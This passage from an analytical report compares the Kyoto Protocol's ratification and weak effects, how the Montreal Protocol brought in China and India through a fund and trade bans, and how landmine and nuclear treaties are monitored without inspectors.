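The protocol grew out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, which set a general aim of preventing dangerous climate change but imposed no binding limits. In 1995 the convention's members decided in Berlin to negotiate numerical targets for industrialised countries but to add no new duties for developing ones. They reasoned that countries that had grown rich by burning fossil fuels should act first. That year the United States emitted 19.65 tons of carbon dioxide per person and India 0.88, according to Aichele and Felbermayr's *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011).

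The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, covered six greenhouse gases. Industrialised countries promised to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. The European Union promised a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Japan and Canada 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. The EU then divided its target among its members, so Germany had to cut by 21% while Spain could increase by 15%. A country that exceeded its limit could buy unused allowances from another country with a target, or credits from projects that reduced emissions elsewhere.

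China and India both joined in August 2002, according to the United Nations treaty record, but as developing countries they had no targets.

The US Senate objected to this arrangement before the protocol was written. In July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless it also limited developing countries' emissions in the same period, nor any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the other governments in Kyoto knew that the United States would probably not ratify. They kept the Berlin terms anyway. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

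George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, objecting that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would damage the US economy. The United States lost very little by staying out. It would still benefit from other countries' emissions cuts, and Kyoto did not penalize countries that didn't join, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with them.

### How Russia and Japan gained a veto

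Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. No single country could block the treaty under this rule, not even the United States, which had produced 36.1%. But once the United States had refused to ratify, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9%, only 8.9 percentage points above the threshold.

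| Countries staying out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Could the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Just |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Russia, with 17.4%, could now block the treaty alone. Japan, with 8.5%, could block it if any other sizeable country stayed out too. Australia, with 2.1%, was the most likely to stay out, and its government announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify.

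Both countries used this power. Ministers met in Bonn in July 2001 to settle rules that the Kyoto text had left open, especially how much credit a country could claim for the carbon dioxide its managed forests absorbed. Talks in The Hague had collapsed the previous November, largely because European governments thought the United States wanted too much forest credit. In Bonn, those governments accepted generous credits for the countries whose ratification they still needed.

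Japan could claim up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, equal to nearly 4% of its 1990 emissions, when its target was a 6% cut. Canada could claim more than the entire cut it had promised. Russia received 17.6 million tonnes in Bonn and, after complaining, 33 million at the next conference in Marrakesh. The ministers also put off deciding whether penalties for missing a target would be legally binding, and their governments never settled the question.

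The landmine campaigners had obtained a stronger text by going ahead without the United States, but Kyoto's supporters got a weaker one because the 55% rule gave the next-largest emitters the bargaining power the United States had held.

Russia held out longer than Japan. Bush's decision made Russian ratification more important to the treaty but less profitable for Russia, because the United States would have been the biggest buyer of Russia's spare allowances. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its work on ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. Tarasofsky (2005), in *International Environmental Policy*, credited this outcome to a deal that linked trade and environmental issues. Australia ratified in December 2007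 after a change of government, which left the United States as the only country with a Kyoto target that never joined.

### Compliance and the Soviet surplus

Every country that stayed bound by its 2008–2012 target met it, at least on paper. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports, from final emissions data, that 27 of the 36 countries that took part fully stayed within their limits without needing to buy allowances or credits. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) bought enough to cover their combined excess, which was only about 1% of the emissions that Kyoto capped.

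The members emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, but most of this gap had nothing to do with climate policy. After 1990 the economies of Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours collapsed and factories closed. By 1997 their emissions had fallen so far that a limit at the 1990 level gave them allowances they would never need. Critics called this surplus "hot air", because a country that bought the allowances could emit more without the seller cutting anything. Shishlov and colleagues estimated the surplus at 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

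They also estimated that the surplus would have been 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. The members would still have complied with that change alone, or with the hot air alone removed. With both changes, these figures imply that the group would have missed its target by roughly 0.8 billion tonnes a year. The 2008 financial crisis also lowered emissions just as the period began. The good compliance record is therefore very little evidence that the treaty changed what countries did.

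### Canada leaves and others refuse new targets

Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002, more than a year after Bush rejected it. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2011 they were more than 15% above it. That December its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol. He said that meeting its obligations would cost $13.6 billion, according to Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). He argued that a treaty without commitments from the United States and China "will not work", IISD (2011) reported.

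The argument was reasonable, since Canada sells most of its exports to the United States and its companies compete with American ones. But Kent also told parliament that the government had been saying since 2006 that it would not implement Kyoto. The government was also encouraging oil production in Alberta throughout that time. The American absence made leaving easier to defend, but Canada might well have missed its target even if the United States had joined.

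A member could leave Kyoto on one year's notice once it had belonged for three years. Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), a note by the secretariat of the 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC), left uncertain whether Canada still owed the extra reports that showed compliance. Canada stopped supplying them but kept reporting its emissions under the convention.

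A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period and lose the right to sell allowances. These penalties had little effect on a country that had left the treaty. Under the landmine ban, a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Kyoto had no similar restriction, so Canada could withdraw just before the final accounting.

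No other country had formally renounced the protocol, but Japan, Russia and Canada had said in 2010 that they would not accept new commitments, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). In December 2012 the members agreed on the Doha Amendment, which set targets for 2013–2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand did not take on targets. The countries that took them on, mainly the EU and a few others such as Norway, Switzerland and Australia, produced only about 15% of the world's emissions.

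The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the members, or 144 countries, and reached that number only in October 2020. After the required 90 days it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The EU had already been working towards its target under its own laws, so the treaty obligation added very little.

### Whether the targets reduced emissions

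To find out whether Kyoto worked, economists have to estimate what members would have emitted without it. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) compared changes in 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Because governments chose whether to accept a target, as they had with the landmine ban, the two economists needed a variable that predicted this choice but did not itself affect emissions, and they used membership of the International Criminal Court.

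By this method, a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But the researchers also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. Footprints did not fall, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The researchers concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

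In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), the same economists, Aichele and Felbermayr, looked for this leakage in trade between pairs of countries. They divided trade into 12 industries and controlled for year-to-year changes in each country's circumstances. Countries with targets imported about 8% more carbon embodied in goods from countries without targets than they would have otherwise. Those imports were also about 3% more carbon-intensive. The increase was clear in at least five industries, including metals and paper, but textiles and wood products seemed unaffected.

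China's entry into the WTO could also explain some of this. China joined just before most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, and its exports then grew enormously. The controls in the 2011 study partly account for this. The use of the International Criminal Court is more doubtful, because the court's strongest supporters were European governments that were also adopting other environmental policies. The data also end in 2007, before the targets applied. The evidence for some leakage is fairly good, but the evidence that it cancelled the whole saving is much weaker. Most earlier computer models had predicted that leakage would offset between 5% and 40% of the cuts, though one estimate was as high as 130%.

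Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, doubted that the treaty had cut domestic emissions at all. Emissions in most industrialised countries had been fairly flat since 1980, while those in developing countries were rising long before Kyoto. Comparing the two groups without correcting for these earlier trends makes flat emissions look like a success for the treaty.

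Almer and Winkler instead built a "synthetic" version of each of 15 Western countries. Each was a weighted average of places without emissions targets, with weights chosen so that its past emissions and economy resembled the real country's. Any gap between the real and synthetic countries' emissions after the treaty would then be its effect. They ran the test using developing countries for the average, and again using individual US states, which resemble Western countries more closely. They also tried three starting dates: the treaty's adoption, each country's ratification and the treaty's entry into force. No country showed a significant and lasting reduction. The later published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reports "very little evidence" of one.

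The same method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, but that was a far larger shock than a 7% cut. A modest reduction is easy to miss when researchers test one country at a time. American states are also an imperfect comparison, because cheap natural gas began to replace coal there around the start of Kyoto's first period.

*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) used a related method but estimated the effect for the ratifying countries as a group. It found that their emissions were about 7% below the level expected without the treaty. In a Climate Foresight interview, *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun argued that Kyoto was a collective agreement and that judging countries one by one hides its effect. Winkler told the same outlet, in *No, it wasn't successful*, that any reductions were minimal. A group estimate can find a small effect that individual tests miss,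 but it still depends on how well the comparison countries match the industrialised ones.

A study of the EU's carbon market gives some support to Maamoun. The EU opened the market in 2005, largely to help meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016 were about 1.2 billion tons, or 3.8%, lower than they would have been without the market. This was almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto, even though permits were cheap for most of that time.

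Kyoto probably reduced emissions inside its member states by a few percent, mostly in Europe. The worldwide reduction was smaller because of leakage, the shift of some emissions to countries without Kyoto targets. Even a full 7% cut by the members would have been small next to growth elsewhere. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* reports that world carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 33% between 1995 and 2007.

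### Markets, accounting rules and a border charge

Kyoto's institutions, such as emissions trading, have lasted longer than its targets. US negotiators had pressed for trading in Kyoto, citing their country's market in sulphur dioxide permits, while European governments were sceptical. After the United States left, the Europeans built the largest carbon market of the time. It sets a declining limit on emissions from power stations, heavy industry and airlines, and companies must hold a permit for every tonne they emit.

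The credit scheme for developing countries, the Clean Development Mechanism, has a weaker record. It paid for wind farms and other projects, mainly in China and India. But some chemical factories earned so much by destroying a waste gas that they had a reason to produce more of it, and the EU stopped accepting those credits in 2013. Officials and companies in countries without targets did get practice in measuring emissions and selling reductions. China opened its own national carbon market in 2021, and it covers more emissions than Europe's.

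Governments also still use much of Kyoto's system for counting different greenhouse gases in a common unit, reporting emissions every year and having outside experts review the figures.

Parts of the United States adopted Kyoto's aims or methods while the federal government stayed out. On the day the treaty took effect, Seattle's mayor, Greg Nickels, challenged other mayors to meet the 7% emissions cut that the country had rejected, and about 1,000 eventually signed up. Several north-eastern states began to cap emissions from power stations in 2009, and California opened a broader carbon market a few years later. The mayors' promises were not enforceable, and many cities missed them, but the state markets are legally binding. They show that a treaty can influence policy in a country whose national government has refused to join.

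The most forceful response to outsiders came much later, when the EU began charging imports for their carbon on 1 January 2026. European companies had long complained that they paid for carbon while foreign competitors did not, and the EU had given them many free permits to stop them from moving abroad. Aichele and Felbermayr noted in 2011 that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had proposed charging imports instead, and that a US climate bill included such a charge. The American bill failed in the Senate, but the EU passed its own version in 2023.

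The EU's carbon charge covers imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at a price tied to that of European permits, less any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A foreign government that taxes carbon can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to three of these products: steel, cement and aluminium. The timing suggests that the European plan had some influence, but China had for years intended to expand its market.

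The EU's carbon border levy is the closest Kyoto's supporters have come to making outsiders pay, and it took them more than 25 years. It applies only to goods sold in Europe, so a steelmaker can sell its cleanest steel there and the rest elsewhere. The EU imposes the levy under its own law, on foreign producers whether or not their countries have joined a climate treaty.

### The Paris Agreement and the American withdrawals

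By the time Kyoto's successor was negotiated, China had become the largest emitter, and few governments thought another treaty without China or the United States was worthwhile. The Paris Agreement of 2015 therefore calls for every country to set its own target. Members must submit a new plan every five years and report on their progress, but the agreement does not legally require them to reach their targets.

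American law shaped this design, because Barack Obama could join without the Senate only if the agreement created no binding emissions target. In the last hours of the conference, American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and the French hosts changed the word to "should". The United States and China both joined in 2016.

The Paris Agreement's weaker terms brought the United States in but did not keep it there. Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back three months later, and Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025. The second exit took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' formal notice to members, *United States of America* (2025).

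Trump went further on 7 January 2026, when he ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) reported. The list included the 1992 climate convention, which the United States had been the first industrialised country to ratify. No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date the exit takes effect, and the country remains a party until then.

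The Kyoto Protocol itself remains in force with 192 parties, but no country has had a target under it since the end of 2020.

The United States sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, its second absence in a row. American governors and members of Congress went anyway, encouraged by the Democrats' gains in that month's elections, and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). They cannot deliver that while Trump is president. Returning will also be harder than it was for Biden, because only parties to the 1992 convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

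## How China and India came to join the Montreal Protocol

Of the five treaties, only the Montreal Protocol later brought in the large countries that had stayed out. It protects the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its main target in 1987 was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone.

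The protocol started from a much stronger position than the other four treaties because the United States and the other main producers joined at the outset. Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, puts the industrialised countries' share of world CFC output at about 85% and the Soviet Union's at 9–10%. Developing countries together made about 5%, and India made less than half a percent.

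American industry had a commercial reason to accept limits. Du Pont, the largest CFC maker, dropped its opposition in 1986, and European firms alleged that the United States wanted a ban so American companies could sell substitutes. Some of Ronald Reagan's officials still resisted limits. Interior secretary Donald Hodel suggested that Americans use sunscreen and sunglasses instead, but the White House overruled him.

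China and India mattered because of the CFCs they might use later. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that they had about 35% of the world's people, and that by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. It also cites a forecast that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 CFC output even if all four obeyed the treaty.

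That forecast looks somewhat high. The treaty let a developing country use up to 0.3 kilograms per person a year. At that limit, the four countries' 2.3 billion people would have used about 700,000 tonnes a year, compared with a world total of a little over a million in 1986. But even that would have more than offset the industrialised countries' promised halving of production.

### Trade bans and a ten-year delay

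The drafters worried that companies would move their CFC factories to countries outside the treaty, the same kind of leakage that later became a problem for the Kyoto Protocol. They wrote Article 4 partly to prevent this. From 1 January 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members could not export CFCs to non-members.

Members would also list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing them from countries outside the treaty. They had until 1994 to decide whether it was feasible to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They concluded that it was not.

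These bans could hurt countries outside the treaty because its 60 members accounted for more than 90% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals by June 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). A country outside could still make CFCs for itself, but it lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined.

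The treaty also gave developing countries a ten-year grace period on each limit if they stayed under 0.3 kilograms per person. The drafters thought this would do little harm, because developing countries used so little and the millions of tonnes already in the atmosphere would last for decades anyway. India's chief scientific adviser on ozone put the country's output at 0.003 kilograms per person in 1989, a hundredth of the threshold.

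The delay postponed the cost of switching to other chemicals but did not help cover it. To help with that cost, the industrialised countries promised only to "facilitate" access to substitutes and financial help.

### What India and China demanded

India skipped the 1985 Vienna conference that produced the protocol's parent treaty and sent only an observer to Montreal, so the trade restrictions surprised its government. An Indian former head of an international conservation body told Rajan that Indian policy makers tended to dismiss skin cancer, one of the main dangers of ozone loss, as "the white man's problem".

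When the government consulted industry, it found that India had more to lose than it had assumed. Indian factories made about 7,000 tons of CFCs in 1989 and had the capacity to make 15,000. About 80% of the CFCs went into refrigeration and air conditioning. The country had begun to export refrigerators and had surplus CFCs to sell abroad.

At a conference in London in March 1989, India and China refused to join the treaty as it stood. India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, called its promises of technical help "delightfully vague" and proposed a global fund. He told the industrialised countries that the fund would not be charity, since they already made polluters pay at home. China wanted the industrialised countries to provide the new technology free.

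In June India estimated its own costs at $2 billion. Of this, $1.2 billion was for converting factories and making substitutes, and the rest was for ten years of operating costs. This was probably an opening bid. A study for the negotiators later estimated India's extra costs at $1.2 billion, and another put the total for all developing countries at $2 billion or more.

India's bargaining position then improved, partly by accident. At a meeting in Geneva in March 1990, European delegates raised press reports that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq. They took the deal as a threat, but the Indian delegates had known nothing about it. In April India hosted 17 other developing countries in New Delhi to agree on common demands. There it proposed that India and China consult each other before either joined the protocol. China responded warmly, although the two had fought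 a war over their border in 1962 and still disputed it.

By May the United States was the biggest obstacle. Other industrialised countries had accepted the idea of a separate fund with new money, but American officials announced that any help should come from the World Bank's existing resources. Rajan attributes this to fears in the White House that a fund for ozone would lead to similar demands over global warming. American CFC producers, politicians from both parties and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, all urged President George H. W. Bush to reconsider. He dropped his opposition shortly before the treaty's members met in London in June.

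### The London bargain

The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised members pay developing ones the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals, such as the extra cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. The members set a budget of $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million when more countries joined, with China and India chiefly in mind. Thatcher pledged at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

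| What India or China wanted | What the London meeting agreed |
|---|---|
| Industrialised countries to pay all the extra costs | A fund for "agreed" extra costs, additional to existing aid |
| Guaranteed transfer of technology, free of charge in China's version | "Every practicable step" to transfer it on fair terms, with no guarantee |
| An end to the industrialised countries' veto over changes to the schedule | Separate majorities of industrialised and developing countries |
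| The same ban on exports to outsiders for rich and poor members | Agreed |
| An equal right to withdraw | Agreed |
| No limits on developing countries' CFC use | Rejected, with other developing countries also opposed |

Two clauses reduced the risk for developing countries. One states that their ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. The other allows a country that does not get enough help to notify the secretariat, and the members cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

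The same meeting made the treaty much stricter. In 1987 the industrialised countries had promised to halve their CFC production, and they now agreed to end it by 2000. With the ten-year delay, China and India would have to stop by 2010. China and India mostly used their bargaining power to get money and equal treatment, and left the schedule to the industrialised countries, whereas Russia and Japan later used theirs to weaken Kyoto's limits.

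On the last day in London, the Indian and Chinese representatives said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Other countries were joining too, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records 17 accessions since June 1990.

### Money, trade pressure and cheap substitutes

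Pfluger concludes that payments and technology were the main reason both countries joined, and that the trade threat mattered less. The two governments also faced different pressures at home. China's refrigerator makers earned a lot from exports and wanted to keep their foreign customers. Its environment agency lacked money and influence, and stood to gain both by running the Fund's projects. In India, two-thirds of the users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government barely knew how to find, and the environment ministry expected the phase-out to be costly and unpopular.

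The order of events supports Pfluger. The 1987 treaty already contained the trade restrictions and the grace period, but China and India joined only after the decision to create the Fund, both within two years. The timing fits the trade threat almost as well, though, because the ban on imports of products containing CFCs was due to begin in about 1993.

Some evidence points more directly to trade as a reason for joining. Soon after the London meeting, Maneka Gandhi, who had succeeded Ansari as environment minister, said India could not have afforded to stay out for long. She thought it might later have had to sign "without any concessions". South Korea, a major exporter of electronics and cars, joined in early 1992 without getting any money from the Fund.

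In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives more weight to the trade restrictions. He argues that once a treaty covers most of the market, staying out can cost a country more than complying, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Barrett also argues that payments help when countries value the result very differently. Rich countries cared more about the ozone layer than poor ones did, and the Fund cost them much less than ozone loss would have.

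Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in Montreal, considered the trade provisions critical because the protocol had no other real means of enforcement. In *Contrasting approaches* (1999), he counted 168 ratifications. By then, nearly every country that might have bought CFCs from a non-member had joined.

The political scientists Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman, who studied the Fund in the mid-1990s, judged it a partial success. It had helped bring in the large developing countries, but it paid out money slowly. By 1997 India had received about $18 million of the $24 million approved for it, according to *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, by the Indian group Development Alternatives. Both sums were far below the $2 billion India had first asked for. The group also complained that the Fund ignored costs such as retraining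 workers and closing businesses early.

India could accept so little partly because substitutes turned out to be much cheaper than most people had predicted. If substitutes had stayed expensive, donors would have had to put far more money into the Fund, and the members might have hesitated to punish countries that could not afford to switch.

Most likely, the trade restrictions made staying out unattractive in the long run, while the Fund brought China and India in sooner and made joining easier for their governments to defend at home. The restrictions depended on the largest producers already being members, an advantage that an AI treaty without the United States or China would lack.

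### The phase-out and the CFC-11 surprise

The first limit on developing countries, a freeze on CFC use, took effect in 1999. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* reported that the Fund had paid out about $900 million by then. China ended almost all its CFC production in 2007 and India in 2008, ahead of the 2010 deadline, with exceptions for medical inhalers.

In 2018, however, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was apparently making CFC-11 again. Manufacturers had used it mainly to make insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old buildings and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over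 time. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, found some of the users within two months. Its investigators contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues then located much of the source in a 2019 study in *Nature*. They took measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up polluted air from China, and used computer models of the wind to trace where the pollution came from. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. Few stations were well placed to detect the rest, which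 might have come from other parts of China or from other countries.

China's government inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and tightened its rules. Two studies published in 2021 found that by 2019, both global emissions and those from eastern China had fallen to roughly their levels before the increase.

The episode showed that a country could report compliance for years while its companies broke the rules, perhaps without the national government knowing. But China had accepted a duty to stop production and had taken money to do it, so it could not dismiss the evidence the way Russia dismisses criticism of its landmines. Other countries could also detect the violation, because CFC-11 drifts across borders and hardly anyone was supposed to be making it.

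### Kigali and the treaty in 2026

The first replacements for CFCs included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, but less. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to stop making them by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs* (2013). Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

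The members agreed to cut HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of talks and a final session that lasted all night. China and India no longer bargained together. China accepted a limit from 2024 and a cut of 80% by 2045, while India joined a smaller group that accepted a limit from 2028 and a cut of 85% by 2047. The agreement also provides for a ban from 2033 on trade in HFCs with countries that haven't joined it.

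The US Senate had unanimously opposed Kyoto's terms, but it approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. American chemical companies again had substitutes to sell. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and that its peak ozone deficit was about a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was worse, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed this to the weather and said that long-term recovery was still on track. A single year's hole is weak evidence of how well the treaty is working.

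The last complete scientific assessment, from 2022, found a weakness in the treaty's rules. The treaty's definition of production excludes CFCs and HCFCs made as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), so factories may still make them for that purpose. These factories were releasing more of the gases than scientists had expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. Scientists were due to publish the next full assessment at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

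Donors have become less generous. When the members met in Kigali again in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reported that only $360 million of this was new money and $335 million was left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The secretariat called the package adequate, but a large shortfall could give developing countries a reason to invoke the 1990 clause that ties their duties to the money they receive.

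The members also discussed HFC-23, the waste gas that some factories had profited from destroying under Kyoto's credit scheme. Air measurements still show more of it than governments report. The members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). With fewer stations, scientists would find it harder to trace another illegal source like the one in eastern China.

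## Monitoring by campaign groups in place of inspection by states

The landmine and cluster munitions bans have no standing inspectorate. Members report on themselves, and campaign groups check what they can from outside. Air-sampling stations could detect illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifts across borders, but a landmine stays where someone buried it, so outsiders usually learn about it from a victim, a deminer or a photograph.

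### Why the treaties have no inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, has a permanent body of inspectors who visit declared factories and watch governments destroy their stocks. That month Germany hosted a meeting in Bonn on whether the landmine ban should have a similar system. Some governments thought a disarmament treaty needed intrusive checks, while others saw the ban as a humanitarian agreement that would work mainly by changing what armies considered acceptable.

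Mines are also hard to inspect for. They are small and cheap, and an ordinary workshop can make them. Inspectors could confirm that a government had blown up the mines it declared, but they could hardly prove that no unit had kept a few crates. A few hidden crates would matter much less, though, than a few hidden nuclear warheads. The drafters settled for yearly declarations and a procedure for investigating suspected violations. The 2008 cluster munitions ban took the same approach, with a weaker procedure for suspected violations.

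### What members report about themselves

A new member of the landmine ban must report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days and update the report by 30 April every year. The report lists the mines the state holds, those it has destroyed, those it keeps for training, and the areas that contain or may contain mines. No one has the job of auditing the reports, but they are public, so a neighbouring state or a campaigner can compare one year's figures with the next.

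Only 79 of the 163 members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention that owed a report in 2025 had sent one by that year's December meeting, or 48%. The figures come from the treaty's official yearly review, *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Antigua and Barbuda last reported in 2000 and Barbados in 2003. Tuvalu has owed its first report since 2012.

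The lapse is less serious than it looks, because many of the members that did not report have no mines and nothing new to declare. Of the 34 members still clearing land, 26 reported, but the other eight included Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose information would have been useful. Belarus, which had 4,489 mines for training in 2023, did not report either. Fifty-eight members say they keep mines for training, and the other members have to take their word for how many.

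### How the Monitor works

The ICBL created Landmine Monitor in June 1998, nine months before the treaty took effect. In 2008 it also became the research arm of the Cluster Munition Coalition, and in 2010 it took the name Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. It covers states outside the treaties as well as members. ICBL-CMC describes it as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime".

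Most of the work is desk research. Researchers read the official reports, write to governments, collect records from demining agencies and hospitals, and search the local press and social media. Some go on field missions, but the Monitor does not send anyone into a war zone. More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the 2025 edition, with help from local campaigners. The network had more than a hundred researchers in the early 2000s.

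The casualty count includes only recorded cases and changes as national records arrive. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, covered 40 countries and did not yet separate casualties by type of device.

Allegations of use are harder to settle. Researchers have to show that the device was a banned type, that it was laid or fired recently, and who did it. An admission by the government settles all three points. Without one, researchers depend on photographs, factory markings, witnesses and visits by groups such as Human Rights Watch. If they cannot establish one of the points, the Monitor reports the allegation and explains what it could not confirm.

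A committee of five non-governmental groups reviews the text with the editors and campaign staff before publication. The reviewers are not fully independent of the authors. In 2025, Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch sat on the committee and worked on the chapter about states' compliance with the ban. Governments can send corrections.

Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors paid for the Monitor's work in 2025. Of the governments, only the United States is outside the landmine ban. It restricted its money to research on subjects such as contamination, casualties and clearance, so it did not fund the chapter that judges whether states obey the ban.

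Norwegian People's Aid has published a similar report on the nuclear ban, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, since 2018. It compares every country's conduct with the treaty's prohibitions, whether or not the country has joined. Recent editions have found more than 40 countries, mostly nuclear-armed states and their allies, in conflict with at least one prohibition. The Monitor has also questioned whether the treaty allows Kazakhstan, a member, to let Russia test missiles on its territory.

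It relies on the Federation of American Scientists for estimates of the size of arsenals, which combine official disclosures with satellite images. In 2021 analysts in California used such images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China, but they could not tell how many would hold missiles.

### What happened after violations came to light

Yemen joined the landmine ban in 1998. In 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, Republican Guard troops laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. Journalists and Human Rights Watch reported on the casualties in 2013, and campaigners raised the matter with the treaty's members. That November the government admitted that Yemen had violated the treaty, and it promised to investigate.

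No inspector had visited, so publicity was probably the main reason for the admission. It had less effect afterwards. Yemen soon fell into civil war, and the investigation apparently led to no punishments. In December 2025 Yemen was still updating the other members on compliance, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025).

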